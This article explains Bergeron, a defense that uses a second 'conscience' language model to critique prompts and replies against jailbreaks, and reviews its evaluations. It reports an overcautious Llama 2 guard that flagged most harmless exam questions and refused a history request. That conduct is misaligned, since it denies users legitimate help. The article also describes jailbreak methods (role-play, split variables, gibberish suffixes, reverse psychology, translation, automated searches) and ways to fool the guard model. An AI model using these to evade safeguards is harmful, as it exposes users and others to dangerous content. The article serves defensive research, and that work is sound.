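# Bergeron: guarding a language model with a second "conscience" model

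## How Bergeron works

Bergeron protects a large language model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers write to get content the model would normally refuse to give. A second language model checks every prompt before the first model answers and every answer before the user gets it, and writes an objection when it finds something unsafe. The first model receives that objection before it answers or rewrites its answer. Neither model needs extra training. Matthew Pisano and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Northeastern University published the method in November 2023 and last revised it in August 2024. They call the first model the primary model, the second the secondary model, and the written objection a critique. They think of the secondary model as a conscience.

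The name comes from "Harrison Bergeron", a satirical short story by Kurt Vonnegut published in 1961. The story is set in America in 2081, when the law makes everyone equal and intelligent people have to wear an earpiece radio whose noises interrupt their thoughts. Harrison's father, George, can hardly finish an idea because of it. Bergeron similarly gives a language model a second model that interrupts it, though these interruptions are meant to do some good rather than oppress.

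### Safety training and its holes

A language model that has only learned to continue text (a "base model") will continue nearly anything, including a request for help with a burglary, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training rewards the kind of reply that people prefer. The resulting model usually declines harmful requests, and does so in fairly standard phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions.

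Jailbreaks get around this in many ways. One that circulated online asks the model to play an amoral chatbot invented by Niccolò Machiavelli. Another imitates a computer's command line and splits a forbidden word across several variables, so that the word appears only when the model combines them. Others add a suffix of apparent gibberish, which attackers find by automatic search. Qi and colleagues explain that the search usually aims only to make the model likely to begin its reply with something like "Sure, here is", after which the model tends to give the rest of the answer.

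This happens because safety training is shallow. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models token by token through harmful answers (a token is a word or part of one) and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens. Their explanation is that people rarely write training examples in which a reply starts to comply and then refuses, and that a model trained to refuse at once rarely produces the half-compliant replies that a penalty could correct. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer and let the model continue, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer. More than a year later, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still described most safety training methods as having this weakness.

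Someone running a chatbot in 2023 could do little to fix such holes by changing the model itself. Retraining takes data, computing power and access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and customers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did not have that access. A check outside the model handles only the text going in and out, so it can be added to any model. Pisano's thesis *Bergeron* (2024) contrasts this approach with "weight-based" methods. It offers the framework as a complement to them, and much of what Bergeron does relies on a primary model that already has some tendency to refuse.

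### The algorithm

The August 2024 version runs once through these steps:

1. The secondary model reads the user's prompt and writes a critique.
2. If the critique is valid, meaning that it does not end in a verdict of safe, Bergeron adds it to the prompt as the concern of "your conscience". Otherwise the prompt stays as the user wrote it.
3. The primary model answers.
4. The secondary model reads the answer and writes a critique of that.
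5. If this second critique is valid, the primary model receives its own answer back together with the critique, and rewrites it. Otherwise the user gets the first answer word for word.

Pisano and colleagues insist that any implementation must let unflagged text pass through, and they expect most traffic to be of this kind. The primary model then works from the user's exact prompt, so the quality of its answers cannot suffer. However, even these exchanges take three model calls, compared with one for an unguarded model.

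Bergeron turns an ordinary language model into a guard using only a written prompt. The prompt describes the model as a "moral and ethical AI expert in detecting adversarial prompts" and lists things to look out for, such as attempts to persuade the model that it is not a harmless assistant, that it should ignore its instructions, or that its training data was biased. It then instructs the model to examine the text briefly before giving a verdict of either NO CHANGE or ADVERSARIAL, and includes two worked examples. The text to be examined comes last, followed by the word "Explanation:", so that the model naturally continues with an explanation. The explanation is deliberately placed before the verdict because a language model of this kind writes from left to right, so its verdict can draw only on reasoning it has already written.

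The instruction also tells the secondary model to avoid false positives and not to miss any adversarial prompts, but it doesn't specify how to balance the two. The balance therefore depends on which model is used as the guard. In the authors' tests, Llama 2 7B flagged threats more readily than Mistral 7B, a similarly small model, when given the same instruction. Pisano and colleagues chose not to train the secondary model for its job, partly so that any pair of models would fit the framework and partly because they feared that a guard trained on known attacks would do worse on new ones.

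For the rewriting in step 5, the primary model receives a separate instruction to write a similar text with all unsafe topics removed. The instruction includes the unsafe answer and the critique, but not the user's prompt.

In the first version, from November 2023, the secondary model paraphrased the prompt before checking it and rewrote unsafe replies itself. Dropping the paraphrase saves a step, but paraphrasing would probably have scrambled gibberish suffixes, which depend on their exact characters. The primary model now does the rewriting, so the stronger of the two models writes everything the user reads, which is a real gain when the guard is small. The model that produced the unsafe reply therefore also repairs it, but it does so without seeing the jailbreak.

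### Two prompts, start to finish

One attack type in the Bergeron paper is the appeal to authority. The prompt impersonates someone the model might defer to, such as a manager or a superior language model, and then makes a forbidden request. The secondary model reads the prompt, writes a few sentences about the impersonation and the request, and ends with ADVERSARIAL. Bergeron adds those sentences to the prompt, so the primary model receives the critique along with the attack and ideally declines. The secondary model then checks the response. A refusal passes this check and goes to the user. If the primary model complies instead, the check may still catch the result.

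The Bergeron paper includes an exchange about enriching uranium in which the conscience model's effect is visible. Llama 2 on its own explained the isotopes of uranium and went on to mining and milling. With another copy of Llama 2 as its guard, it began by acknowledging that the prompt "may contain forbidden topics", and then declined. No user had explicitly mentioned forbidden topics, so that opening reads like an answer to the conscience's critique.

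Pisano and colleagues built a harmless twin for each of their attacks, using the same trick to make an innocent request. Where an attack uses reverse psychology or an imitated command line to get a plan for a violent revolution, its twin asks for a birthday party plan. Bergeron should leave this exchange unchanged. The secondary model checks the prompt, finds it odd but not dangerous, and ends with NO CHANGE. The primary model then plans the party, the secondary model checks the plan and ends with NO CHANGE again, and the user receives what an unguarded model would have written. If the secondary model mistakes the prompt's odd form for danger, it will flag the harmless request.

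### Why a warning should help

Why put the critique in the prompt at all, when the program could simply refuse? The authors start from something they saw in safety-trained models: these tend to attach disclaimers to dangerous text, even when the dangerous part is already written. They expect a disclaimer to change what comes after it, and put the expectation as an inequality:

P(unsafe token | disclaimer, context) < P(unsafe token | context)

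P is the probability that the model gives to its next token, given the text to the right of the bar. An unsafe token is one that continues harmful content. The context is the prompt and the reply so far, and the disclaimer is a passage that marks the subject as dangerous. The formula means that a harmful continuation is less likely after a disclaimer than without one.

Each token a language model generates becomes context for the next, so a disclaimer influences only the text that follows it. According to the Bergeron paper, a jailbroken model would eventually produce a disclaimer, but the role-play or the demand to begin with "Sure" delays it until the harmful content is out. Bergeron has the secondary model write the disclaimer and places it before the reply's first token, where no jailbreak can delay it.

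The argument is attractive, but the authors expect the inequality to hold and did not measure it. They could have compared the probabilities with and without a disclaimer in Llama 2 and Mistral, whose weights are public, but they report no such comparison. They also leave switching off one check at a time to future work, so their results cannot separate the effect of the warning in the prompt from that of the rewriting. They believe that presenting the critique as a "conscience" helps, but they give no figures for the same critique under a plainer name.

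A few words of disclaimer can make the rest of a reply less likely to be harmful, even in a model that hasn't been trained to refuse. The closest measurement of this effect comes from Qi and colleagues, who were studying something else. They took base models, which had no safety training, and forced each reply to begin with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2 7B, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma 7B, a small model from Google. The most effective phrase for both was "I apologize, but I cannot".

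But those words were in the reply, while Bergeron's warning is in the prompt, next to the attacker's text, so the reply can still begin with "Sure." Later work does not close this gap. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports experiments on diffusion language models, which fill in a whole reply over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. Fixing a refusal phrase in the reply at the start of that process made attacks fail more often wherever the phrase stood, and most often when it stood at the front, but the phrase was still part of the model's own output. A warning in the prompt may have an effect of similar size, but that is only a reasonable guess. Pisano and colleagues report a small sign that the two work differently. In some cases, the primary model treated the critique as a message to acknowledge and confirmed that it had noted it, without giving a proper answer. This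 happened much less with larger models such as GPT-3.5.

A disclaimer can also make useful tokens less likely. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested agents, models that carry out tasks step by step, by making every reply open with a safety phrase. When an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B had to start with "I can't", it refused more harmful tasks and fewer attacks succeeded against it, but the method also led to many harmless tasks being refused. Bergeron inserts its disclaimer only after an alarm, so this problem is limited to false alarms, and its extent depends on the guard.

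### Weak points in the design

Some of Bergeron's limits are clear from the algorithm itself. The first is that the secondary model can only advise, not block a reply. Even when it finds a serious problem, the primary model still writes what the user reads, and may follow the advice poorly or ignore it. The authors accept this for the sake of helpfulness, since a model that has been told what is wrong with a request can sometimes answer the acceptable part, where a blocking filter would return a stock refusal.

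The second check receives the reply without the prompt that produced it. This keeps the attacker's persuasion from reaching the guard directly a second time, but the guard can miss harm that only the prompt reveals. One attack in the paper tells a story about making "ketchup gas" and has a character ask for mustard in place of ketchup. The danger is plain in the reply because it contains the words "mustard gas". If an attacker instead had the model keep saying "ketchup", the reply would look like nonsense about a condiment to any reader who had not seen the prompt. Some later classifiers read the prompt and the reply together.

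The missing prompt also causes problems in the rewriting. In one printed example, Mistral 7B without Bergeron defends Adolf Hitler in response to a jailbreak about who was most unfairly judged in the 1900s. With Bergeron, the final reply begins "The text suggests a concerning pattern" and discusses the bias in "the text", which the user has never seen. The reply is safer than the original but makes no sense as an answer to the question.

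Bergeron also sends the rewritten reply to the user without checking it. Tests by Pisano and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem, since Mistral flagged more attacks as a guard than it repaired as a primary model. They propose repeating the critique and correction until the text passes, but note that this would take much more computing power.

The secondary model has to read a jailbreak to judge it, and it is a language model with the same kinds of vulnerabilities as the primary model. An attacker can write a prompt with one passage aimed at each model, and because the design is public, the attacker knows which verdict to aim for. Bergeron acknowledges this risk and includes warnings about such manipulation in the secondary model's instruction. It also argues that a missed attack leaves the primary model no weaker than before. If the verdict is NO CHANGE, Bergeron passes the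 prompt on unchanged without telling the primary model that it is safe, so the primary model still has whatever defenses it learned in training.

The argument holds for missed attacks, but it does not cover attacks designed to trigger the alarm. The secondary model writes its critique as free text with the attacker's words in view, and Bergeron then presents that critique to the primary model as coming from its own conscience. If an attacker could steer the critique's wording, the primary model would trust that text more than the prompt alone. The paper reports no attempt to do this, so the difficulty is unknown.

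## The authors' own tests: attacks stopped and false alarms raised

Pisano and colleagues tested both versions of Bergeron by sending it jailbreaks and measuring the share that produced an unsafe reply, called the attack success rate. For the final version, they also measured how often the secondary model flagged harmless text. Bergeron cut GPT-3.5's attack success rate from 47.5% to 6% when the secondary model was also GPT-3.5. With Llama 2 as the secondary model, the rate fell to 3%, but Llama 2 also flagged 95% of ordinary exam questions. These models were current in 2023 and early 2024, and the results may not carry over to newer ones.

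### Two rounds of testing

The first round of tests, in November 2023, used 84 adversarial prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the replies. Bergeron cut the attack success rate from 40% to 8% for GPT-3.5, but only from 57% to 46% for Llama 2 7B and from 52% to 48% for Mistral 7B. Some types of attack succeeded more often with Bergeron than without it.

For the final version, the authors used 96 adversarial prompts of 15 types. They wrote eleven of the templates themselves, took three from jailbreakchat.com, a website that collected jailbreaks, and made the last type by attaching gibberish suffixes from earlier research. They combined each template with 5 to 12 concrete requests on topics such as violence, illegal drugs and fraud. The translation type consists of jailbreaks that had already worked in English, translated partly or fully into Javanese, Uyghur or Russian.

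Two members of the research team judged the replies. They counted a reply as unsafe if it contained unsafe information that was not in the prompt, even if that information was wrong. Replies that only repeated the prompt or failed to answer counted as safe.

The two raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) gives an example in which raters agree on 91% of replies and chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.82. At the same chance level, a kappa of 0.79 means agreement on about 90% of replies. That is good agreement, but both raters had a stake in the result, and the authors mention no step to hide which system had written a reply.

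The authors also had GPT-4 judge the final replies, but it often overestimated the number of unsafe ones, by up to 20%, so they left out its figures. Later research partly supports that decision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to jailbreaks and found that the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance and tended to overstate attack success. However, GPT-4 was not among the four, and the sample was hard because it contained only replies that another automatic judge had already called harmful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges contradict one another on the same text but do better with explicit harms such as violence, which make up much of the Bergeron set.

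Could the change of judge explain why Bergeron looks so much better in the final version? Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula that helps here:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe replies that the judge labels unsafe, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies that it labels unsafe. If both rates are the same with and without the defense, the measured drop in attack success equals the true drop multiplied by (TPR − FPR). For example, a judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20% would turn a true drop of 40 points into a measured drop of 30, understating the defense's effect.

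A judge with fixed error rates would shrink every model's drop by the same factor, though, and the three drops grew by different factors. Between the two rounds, the drop grew from 4 to 43 points for Mistral and from 11 to 43.5 for Llama 2, but only from 32 to 41.5 for GPT-3.5. The prompts and Bergeron's design had also changed. The authors never changed the judge, the prompts or the design alone, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

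### Attacks stopped

The table below gives the attack success rates in the final tests. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the rate without Bergeron by the rate with it.

| Primary model | Secondary model | Without Bergeron | With Bergeron | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 20.5% | 4.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 6% | 7.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 72.5% | 29.5% | 2.5 |
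| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | 50.5% | 7% | 7.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | 47.5% | 3% | 15.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | 47.5% | 16% | 3.0 |

The paper's abstract describes models with Bergeron as "nearly seven times more resistant to attacks" on average. The authors don't show how they got this number, but it is probably the mean of the six ratios, which is 6.8. That mean depends heavily on the pairing of GPT-3.5 with a Llama 2 guard, and drops to 5.0 without it. Averaging the attack success rates before taking the ratio gives a still lower figure. Over the four rows in which a model guards itself, the mean rate falls from about 48% to about 12%, or roughly fourfold. Fourfold is probably the fairer summary, because a mean of ratios gives great weight to any row where the final rate is close to zero.

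With GPT-3.5 as the primary model, the result ranged from 3% to 16% depending on the guard. Even a 7-billion-parameter Mistral guard removed two thirds of the much larger model's failures. The authors suspect that GPT-3.5 helped, because it tends to attach disclaimers even to its unsafe replies, which a small guard can detect.

Some of the failures that Bergeron removed were not very dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize jailbreak studies for counting harmless requests as harmful, such as a test prompt asking for tips on using adult dating apps. The Bergeron prompts are mostly better, but 12 of the 96 only try to make the model rude or insulting. These account for about 11 of the 45.5 failures of unguarded GPT-3.5 (the half comes from averaging two raters). One reply printed as a failure is a television scene in which a crooked politician loses his temper with a reporter over dolphins.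 Leaving out these 12 prompts hardly changes the result, since Bergeron still cuts GPT-3.5's failure rate from about 41% to about 7%.

Bergeron handled reverse psychology attacks worst. These prompts ask how *not* to do something dangerous, and a helpful model responds by listing the steps to avoid. They still succeeded 70 to 80% of the time when a GPT model guarded itself. GPT-3.5 as guard flagged only one of the five prompts, presumably because a question about what to avoid looks like a question about safety. The four it missed make up most of the six or so failures behind the 6% in the table.

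On requests for personal information, attack success against Mistral rose from 60% without Bergeron to 100% with Bergeron when Mistral also served as the guard. The detection records suggest that Bergeron didn't cause this rise. As the guard, Mistral flagged none of the five prompts and none of the replies, so Bergeron passed everything through unchanged. The authors generated all text with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.7, so a model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. If the detection records come from the same runs as the attack results, as the authors indicate, the whole rise is due to chance.

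Every figure for a single attack type is uncertain, because each type has five prompts and one prompt is worth 20 points. Chance can make Bergeron look better as easily as worse. Llama 2 also got worse on reverse psychology, from 10% to 30%, a difference of one prompt. The authors conclude that Bergeron consistently improves the defense on each of the 15 types, but their own tables don't support that. The overall result is much more reliable, because a fall from 45.5 failures to 6 is far too large to be chance.

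### Attacks detected and attacks defended

With GPT-3.5 as the guard, Bergeron defended against 94% of the attacks, although the guard flagged 83%. The figures can differ because the primary model may still refuse an attack that the guard misses. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, defines a successful attack as one that gets past both the guardrail and the model's own safety training.

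The guard flagged 80 of the 96 attacks and missed 16. Only about 6 of the 96 ended in an unsafe reply, so at least 10 of the missed attacks failed anyway. The authors present this as an example of Bergeron's redundancy, which is partly right, but unguarded GPT-3.5 already resisted just over half of the attacks, and some of those 10 would have failed with no guard in place. This may be true of the personal information prompts. The guard missed three of the five and none succeeded, but unguarded GPT-3.5 had also resisted most of them.

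Mistral, by contrast, flagged 79% of the attacks but defended against only 70.5%, so at least eight flagged attacks still ended in an unsafe reply. Either Mistral replied unsafely despite the warning in the prompt or it rewrote its reply badly. Better detection would not help in these cases. Llama 2 had a smaller gap, flagging 97% and defending against 93%.

### False alarms

The authors measured false alarms with two sets of harmless prompts. The first, which they call mundane prompts, contains harmless counterparts of the 96 attacks. The second has 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, with five from each of its 57 subjects. These questions stand in for ordinary use. An exchange counts as flagged if the guard flags the prompt, the reply or both.

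| Secondary model | Mundane prompts flagged | MMLU questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 95% |

GPT-3.5's false alarms were concentrated in a few types of prompt. It flagged all seven harmless prompts with a gibberish suffix and four of the five translated ones, but none of the harmless prompts in nine other types. It also flagged every attack with a suffix, so it was evidently reacting to the gibberish rather than the request. This didn't improve safety in these tests, since suffix attacks never worked on GPT-3.5 even without a guard. The authors think OpenAI may have trained the model specifically against such prompts. The false alarms might cause more trouble for people who write in Javanese for innocent reasons than for people who add strings of symbols to their questions. The tests can't settle this,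 because the translated prompts were also manipulative in form.

Llama 2, given the same instruction as the other guards, flagged 97% of the attacks, 85% of their harmless counterparts and 95% of the exam questions. The authors attribute this to aggressive safety training. They also saw the model sometimes describe unsafe content that wasn't in the text and then protect against it. The 3% in the attack table, the best result in the paper, therefore comes from a guard that flagged exam questions almost as often as attacks.

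The authors combine detection and false alarms into an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks flagged, FP the number of harmless prompts flagged, and FN the number of attacks missed. On the 96 attacks and 96 mundane prompts, GPT-3.5 has a TP of 80, an FP of 20 and an FN of 16, so its F1 is 160 / 196, or 0.82. Mistral scores 0.85 because it raises few false alarms, which makes up for the attacks it misses. Llama 2 scores 0.69.

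A score of 0.69 is close to worthless, because a guard that flagged every prompt without reading it would score 0.67 (TP = 96, FP = 96 and FN = 0, which gives 192 / 288). The score also assumes that half of all prompts are attacks. If one request in a thousand were an attack and the rest resembled exam questions, Mistral's 4% false-alarm rate would produce about 40 false alarms for every attack.

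The authors also state that GPT-3.5 and Mistral had false alarm rates of "less than 10%" on their harmless prompts. This is true of Mistral on each set, but true of GPT-3.5 only if the two sets are pooled. GPT-3.5 raised 20 false alarms on the mundane prompts and about 3 on the exam questions, or about 23 out of 381 (6%). The pooled rate is well below the 21% on mundane prompts because there are three times as many exam questions. GPT-4's rate is above 10% on both sets.

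### What a false alarm does to the answer

An alarm from the guard does not have to lead to a refusal, because the primary model still writes the answer. After a mistaken warning about a harmless request to plan a birthday party, the primary model can still plan the party. If it is told to remove unsafe topics from a safe reply, it may change very little.

One of the suffix attacks asked for the best justifications for forceful colonization. Llama 2 alone listed economic, political and religious motives. With a second Llama 2 as guard, the model wrote that it had felt "a sense of unease" at the prompt, declined to justify colonization, and proposed a balanced account of the historical context instead. This offered more than a refusal, but a history student who wanted to know how colonizers defended themselves would have found the unguarded answer more useful.

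The authors did not measure how often false alarms led to refusals or worse answers. Their raters checked for unsafe content but did not score helpfulness. The authors also did not mark the answers to the MMLU questions, because they considered the sample too small for a fair evaluation. They inferred that performance would barely suffer, since a guard that rarely raises an alarm rarely interferes. This is reasonable for GPT-3.5 and Mistral, which had false alarm rates of 1% and 4%. It does not apply to GPT-4, at 13%, or to Llama 2, where the guard raised an alarm on almost every exam question.

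### Fixed prompts, one try each

The authors fixed all of the attacks in advance. They chose templates that worked on unguarded models and sent the same prompts to Bergeron. Nobody tried to write a prompt that would fool both models, or changed one after seeing it fail, as a real attacker who knew about the guard would. The attack success rates therefore show how well Bergeron stops jailbreaks already in circulation, and they probably underestimate how often an attacker who adapts would succeed.

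The results also appear to rest on one reply per prompt, while an attacker can send the same prompt many times. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent 160 unmodified test prompts to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. Many of those prompts were not really harmful, so the 83% is inflated, but repetition clearly matters. Bergeron's guard would have to catch every harmful reply that repeated tries produce, and its own verdicts also vary from run to run.

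The authors never tested Bergeron's parts separately, but the results with Llama 2 as the guard give a rough idea of what the warnings and rewrites achieve without good judgment behind them. Llama 2 objected to nearly every exchange, so GPT-3.5 received a warning or a request to rewrite almost regardless of what the user had asked, and the success rate of attacks on it fell to 3%. A fixed warning attached to every prompt might therefore stop many of the same attacks without any guard. That comparison would have been easy to run, and without it, it is hard to estimate how much the guard's judgment adds beyond the effect of a warning.

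Readers must request the prompts and recorded replies from the authors to recount the unsafe replies or check whether the mundane prompts got useful answers.

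## An independent test, and what Bergeron costs to run

The main outside test of Bergeron is *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the University of New South Wales, Delft University of Technology and Nanyang Technological University. The study ran nine attacks against seven defenses on three models: Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama 2. Bergeron let through 11 to 29% of the attacks, depending on the model, and about 98% of ordinary instructions. By the study's averages, no other defense came close to matching it on both measures. No later study appears to have tested Bergeron itself.

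The amount of computation Bergeron adds depends mostly on the size of the secondary model. The Bergeron paper estimates that a small secondary model adds about 10% to the computation a very large primary model needs for a harmless prompt, but one as large as the primary model triples the computation. Either way, users have to wait for the whole answer before they see any of it.

### How the test worked

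Xu and colleagues began with 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories such as fraud and privacy violation. Four of the nine attacks use ready-made material. One uses 78 jailbreak templates from earlier research. Jailbroken uses 29 tricks, such as encoding the request in Base64. DeepInception wraps the question in nested science-fiction stories, and Parameters asks the question directly while varying settings such as temperature.

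The other five attacks search for a prompt that works. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to write plausible requests and revise them based on the target's replies. GPTFuzz mutates existing templates. AutoDAN and GCG need access to the target's internals, so the team couldn't run them on GPT-3.5.

The study's two main measures are simple ratios:

defense passing rate = malicious prompts that get past the defense / malicious prompts sent

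benign success rate = harmless prompts that get through / harmless prompts sent

The harmless prompts were 805 instructions, apparently from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. The team also used AlpacaEval's method to score the quality of the answers.

The attacks produced nearly 200,000 replies, too many to read. Xu and colleagues labeled a random sample of 1,068 by hand, counting a reply as harmful only if it was malicious and answered the question. They then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier reached 92% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for GPT-4.

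### What got through

The first three columns of figures give each model's average defense passing rate, so lower is better. The last column gives the range of benign success rates across the three models.

| Defense | Llama 2 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Ordinary instructions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergeron | 10.8% | 29.1% | 16.9% | 98–99% |
| SmoothLLM | 33.9% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 89–94% |
| RA-LLM | 38.1% | 40.6% | 48.0% | 76–88% |
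| Perplexity filter | 34.8% | 41.5% | not tested | 69–76% |
| LLM Guard | 48.5% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 99% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 81.7% | 89.9% | 92.6% | almost 100% |
| Aegis | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0–1% |

SmoothLLM and RA-LLM send the model several randomly altered copies of a prompt, on the theory that alterations are more likely to break a jailbreak than a legitimate request. The perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, which blocks gibberish suffixes but also some harmless prompts. LLM Guard and Aegis are open-source projects.

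Aegis has the best safety figures because it blocked nearly everything, including all 805 ordinary instructions in two of the three tests. OpenAI's moderation tool of the time passed almost every ordinary instruction, but also most of the jailbreaks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that newer defenses still block too much. On Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety figure refused 74 to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

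Bergeron did particularly well against attacks in fluent, ordinary language. It let through 23 to 33% of the PAIR and TAP prompts, while LLM Guard let through at least 97% of them on every model. These prompts contain no gibberish for a filter to detect. In a typical one, a worried parent asks for help with a video.

Bergeron did worst on Vicuna, where nearly half of the AutoDAN prompts and 42% of the GPTFuzz prompts still worked. Without a defense, Vicuna was also much easier to jailbreak than Llama 2, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Llama 2's safety training. A weak primary model is a particular problem for Bergeron because the primary model has to act on the guard's warnings. Mistral also had trouble doing this in the Bergeron paper's tests.

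Bergeron's answers to harmless instructions were not always the best. The study compares it on quality with the two other defenses that have the model generate new answers:

| Defense | Llama 2 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergeron | 5.65 | 4.78 | 8.01 |
| SmoothLLM | 6.21 | 2.24 | 9.13 |
| RA-LLM | 5.47 | 0.75 | 7.89 |

Higher scores are better. Xu and colleagues don't explain the scale, but the scores are probably the percentages of answers that an automatic judge preferred to a reference model's. SmoothLLM scored higher than Bergeron on two of the three models. The study gives no scores for the models without a defense, so it doesn't show how much Bergeron lowers the quality of answers.

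### Replayed attacks

Xu and colleagues evidently kept the malicious prompts that had succeeded against the unguarded models and replayed them against each defense. For example, the 78 templates beat unguarded Vicuna in 13,161 of 23,100 attempts, and the Vicuna defense test contains exactly 13,161 template prompts. The numbers match for every attack on every model.

This makes Xu's percentages hard to compare with those in the Bergeron paper, which are shares of all prompts, including those the unguarded model resisted. With a Mistral guard, attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 16% of the time in the Bergeron paper's tests, almost the same as Xu's 16.9%. But unguarded GPT-3.5 had failed on only 47.5% of the paper's prompts, so about a third of the attacks that worked without the guard still worked with it. Xu's 16.9% is about half that rate, a better result for Bergeron.

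Some of that may be luck, because a jailbreak that worked once can fail on the next try even without a guard. If the team judged Bergeron by its final answers, such failures counted as successes for Bergeron, as they did for SmoothLLM and RA-LLM, but not for a filter that only reads the prompt. The effect could be large for the Parameters attack, which asks plain harmful questions and relies entirely on changing the model's settings. LLM Guard and the moderation tool let through 91 to 100% of these prompts, compared with 7 to 21% for Bergeron. If the replay used ordinary settings, the primary model may have refused many of them without Bergeron's help. Replaying the prompts against the undefended models would have measured this effect, but the study reports no such run.

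Replaying also weakened the attacks that search for a working prompt. PAIR normally revises its prompt until the target complies, and it could do the same using Bergeron's replies. Here, PAIR had searched for prompts that worked on the unguarded model, and the test only replayed those prompts against Bergeron, so PAIR, like the other eight attacks, did not adapt to the guard.

Even without adapting, an attacker needs only one prompt to work. Bergeron let through 4,213 template prompts on Vicuna, or about 70 for each of the 60 questions, compared with about five per question on GPT-3.5 and one on Llama 2. Xu and colleagues report how many questions an attack eventually cracked for undefended models, but not for defended ones. Repeated tries can greatly raise an attack's success rate. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), an attack called SeqBreak got past one trained guard in 35% of single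 tries on one target model, but in 97% of cases when it could try repeatedly.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 replies to each unchanged harmful request and got an attack success rate of 100% by keyword matching, but 50% with a language model as judge. The trained classifier used by Xu and colleagues is much more accurate than keyword matching, which was 78% accurate on their data. But the classifier is still wrong 8% of the time, so it can't measure passing rates of 4 to 8% very precisely, and several of Bergeron's rates are in that range.

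### What the averages hide

The averages give every attack type equal weight, regardless of how many prompts it has. On GPT-3.5, 13 DeepInception prompts count as much as 5,000 template prompts. On Llama 2, DeepInception had never worked, so there were no prompts to replay, but the average still counts it as a 0% passing rate. Leaving it out raises Bergeron's average from 10.8% to 12.2%.

With every prompt weighted equally instead, Bergeron let through 8.0% on Llama 2, 28.4% on Vicuna and 8.6% on GPT-3.5. These figures look better, but on Vicuna its lead over LLM Guard, which let through 33.0%, shrinks to 4.6 points. Two thirds of the Vicuna prompts were templates, and LLM Guard stopped 88% of those, while Bergeron stopped 68%. A lightweight filter like LLM Guard may be the better choice against well-known jailbreaks, but Bergeron has a clear advantage on less familiar ones.

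### Why so few false alarms?

The Bergeron paper found that some guards flagged a fifth or more of harmless prompts, but in the independent test about 98% of ordinary instructions passed. The high rates came mainly from the paper's mundane prompts, which imitate jailbreaks, unlike the AlpacaEval instructions used in the independent test.

The two teams may also have counted different events. The Bergeron paper counted every flag as an alarm, even if the user still got a good answer. Xu and colleagues counted instructions that passed the defense. They don't explain how they applied this to Bergeron, which never blocks anything, but a harmless request that drew a warning and then a normal answer could well count as passing.

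The choice of guard could also explain the result. Neither the paper nor Xu's master's thesis, *Demystifying LLM Attacks And Defense* (2024), which reports the same tests, names the secondary model. The team's published code, *LLM Jailbreak Attack-Defense Arena*, uses Mistral by default. If the tests also used it, a 98% pass rate is about what one would expect, because Mistral raised few false alarms on ordinary questions in the original Bergeron tests.

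It is also unclear which version of Bergeron Xu and colleagues tested. They cite the 2023 paper, and the official code repository, Pisano's *Project Bergeron*, has no numbered releases. They finished their revision in May 2024, three months before the final Bergeron paper came out. They may have tested the original design, in which the secondary model paraphrased prompts, so their results may not apply to the final one.

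### Counting the model calls

Bergeron calls the secondary model twice per prompt. It calls the primary model once, or twice if the secondary model flags the reply. Pisano and colleagues report an average of 1.25 calls to the primary model for an adversarial prompt and 1.02 for a mundane one. They exclude the setups with Llama 2 as the secondary model because it overreacts.

By these averages, only about 2% of mundane prompts led to a rewrite, although the guards in question flagged 7 to 22% of them. Most false alarms must therefore have concerned the prompt alone, adding a warning without triggering a rewrite.

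To estimate the computing cost, the authors multiply the number of calls by the size of the model. Relative to an unguarded model, this gives:

cost = primary calls + 2 × (secondary size / primary size)

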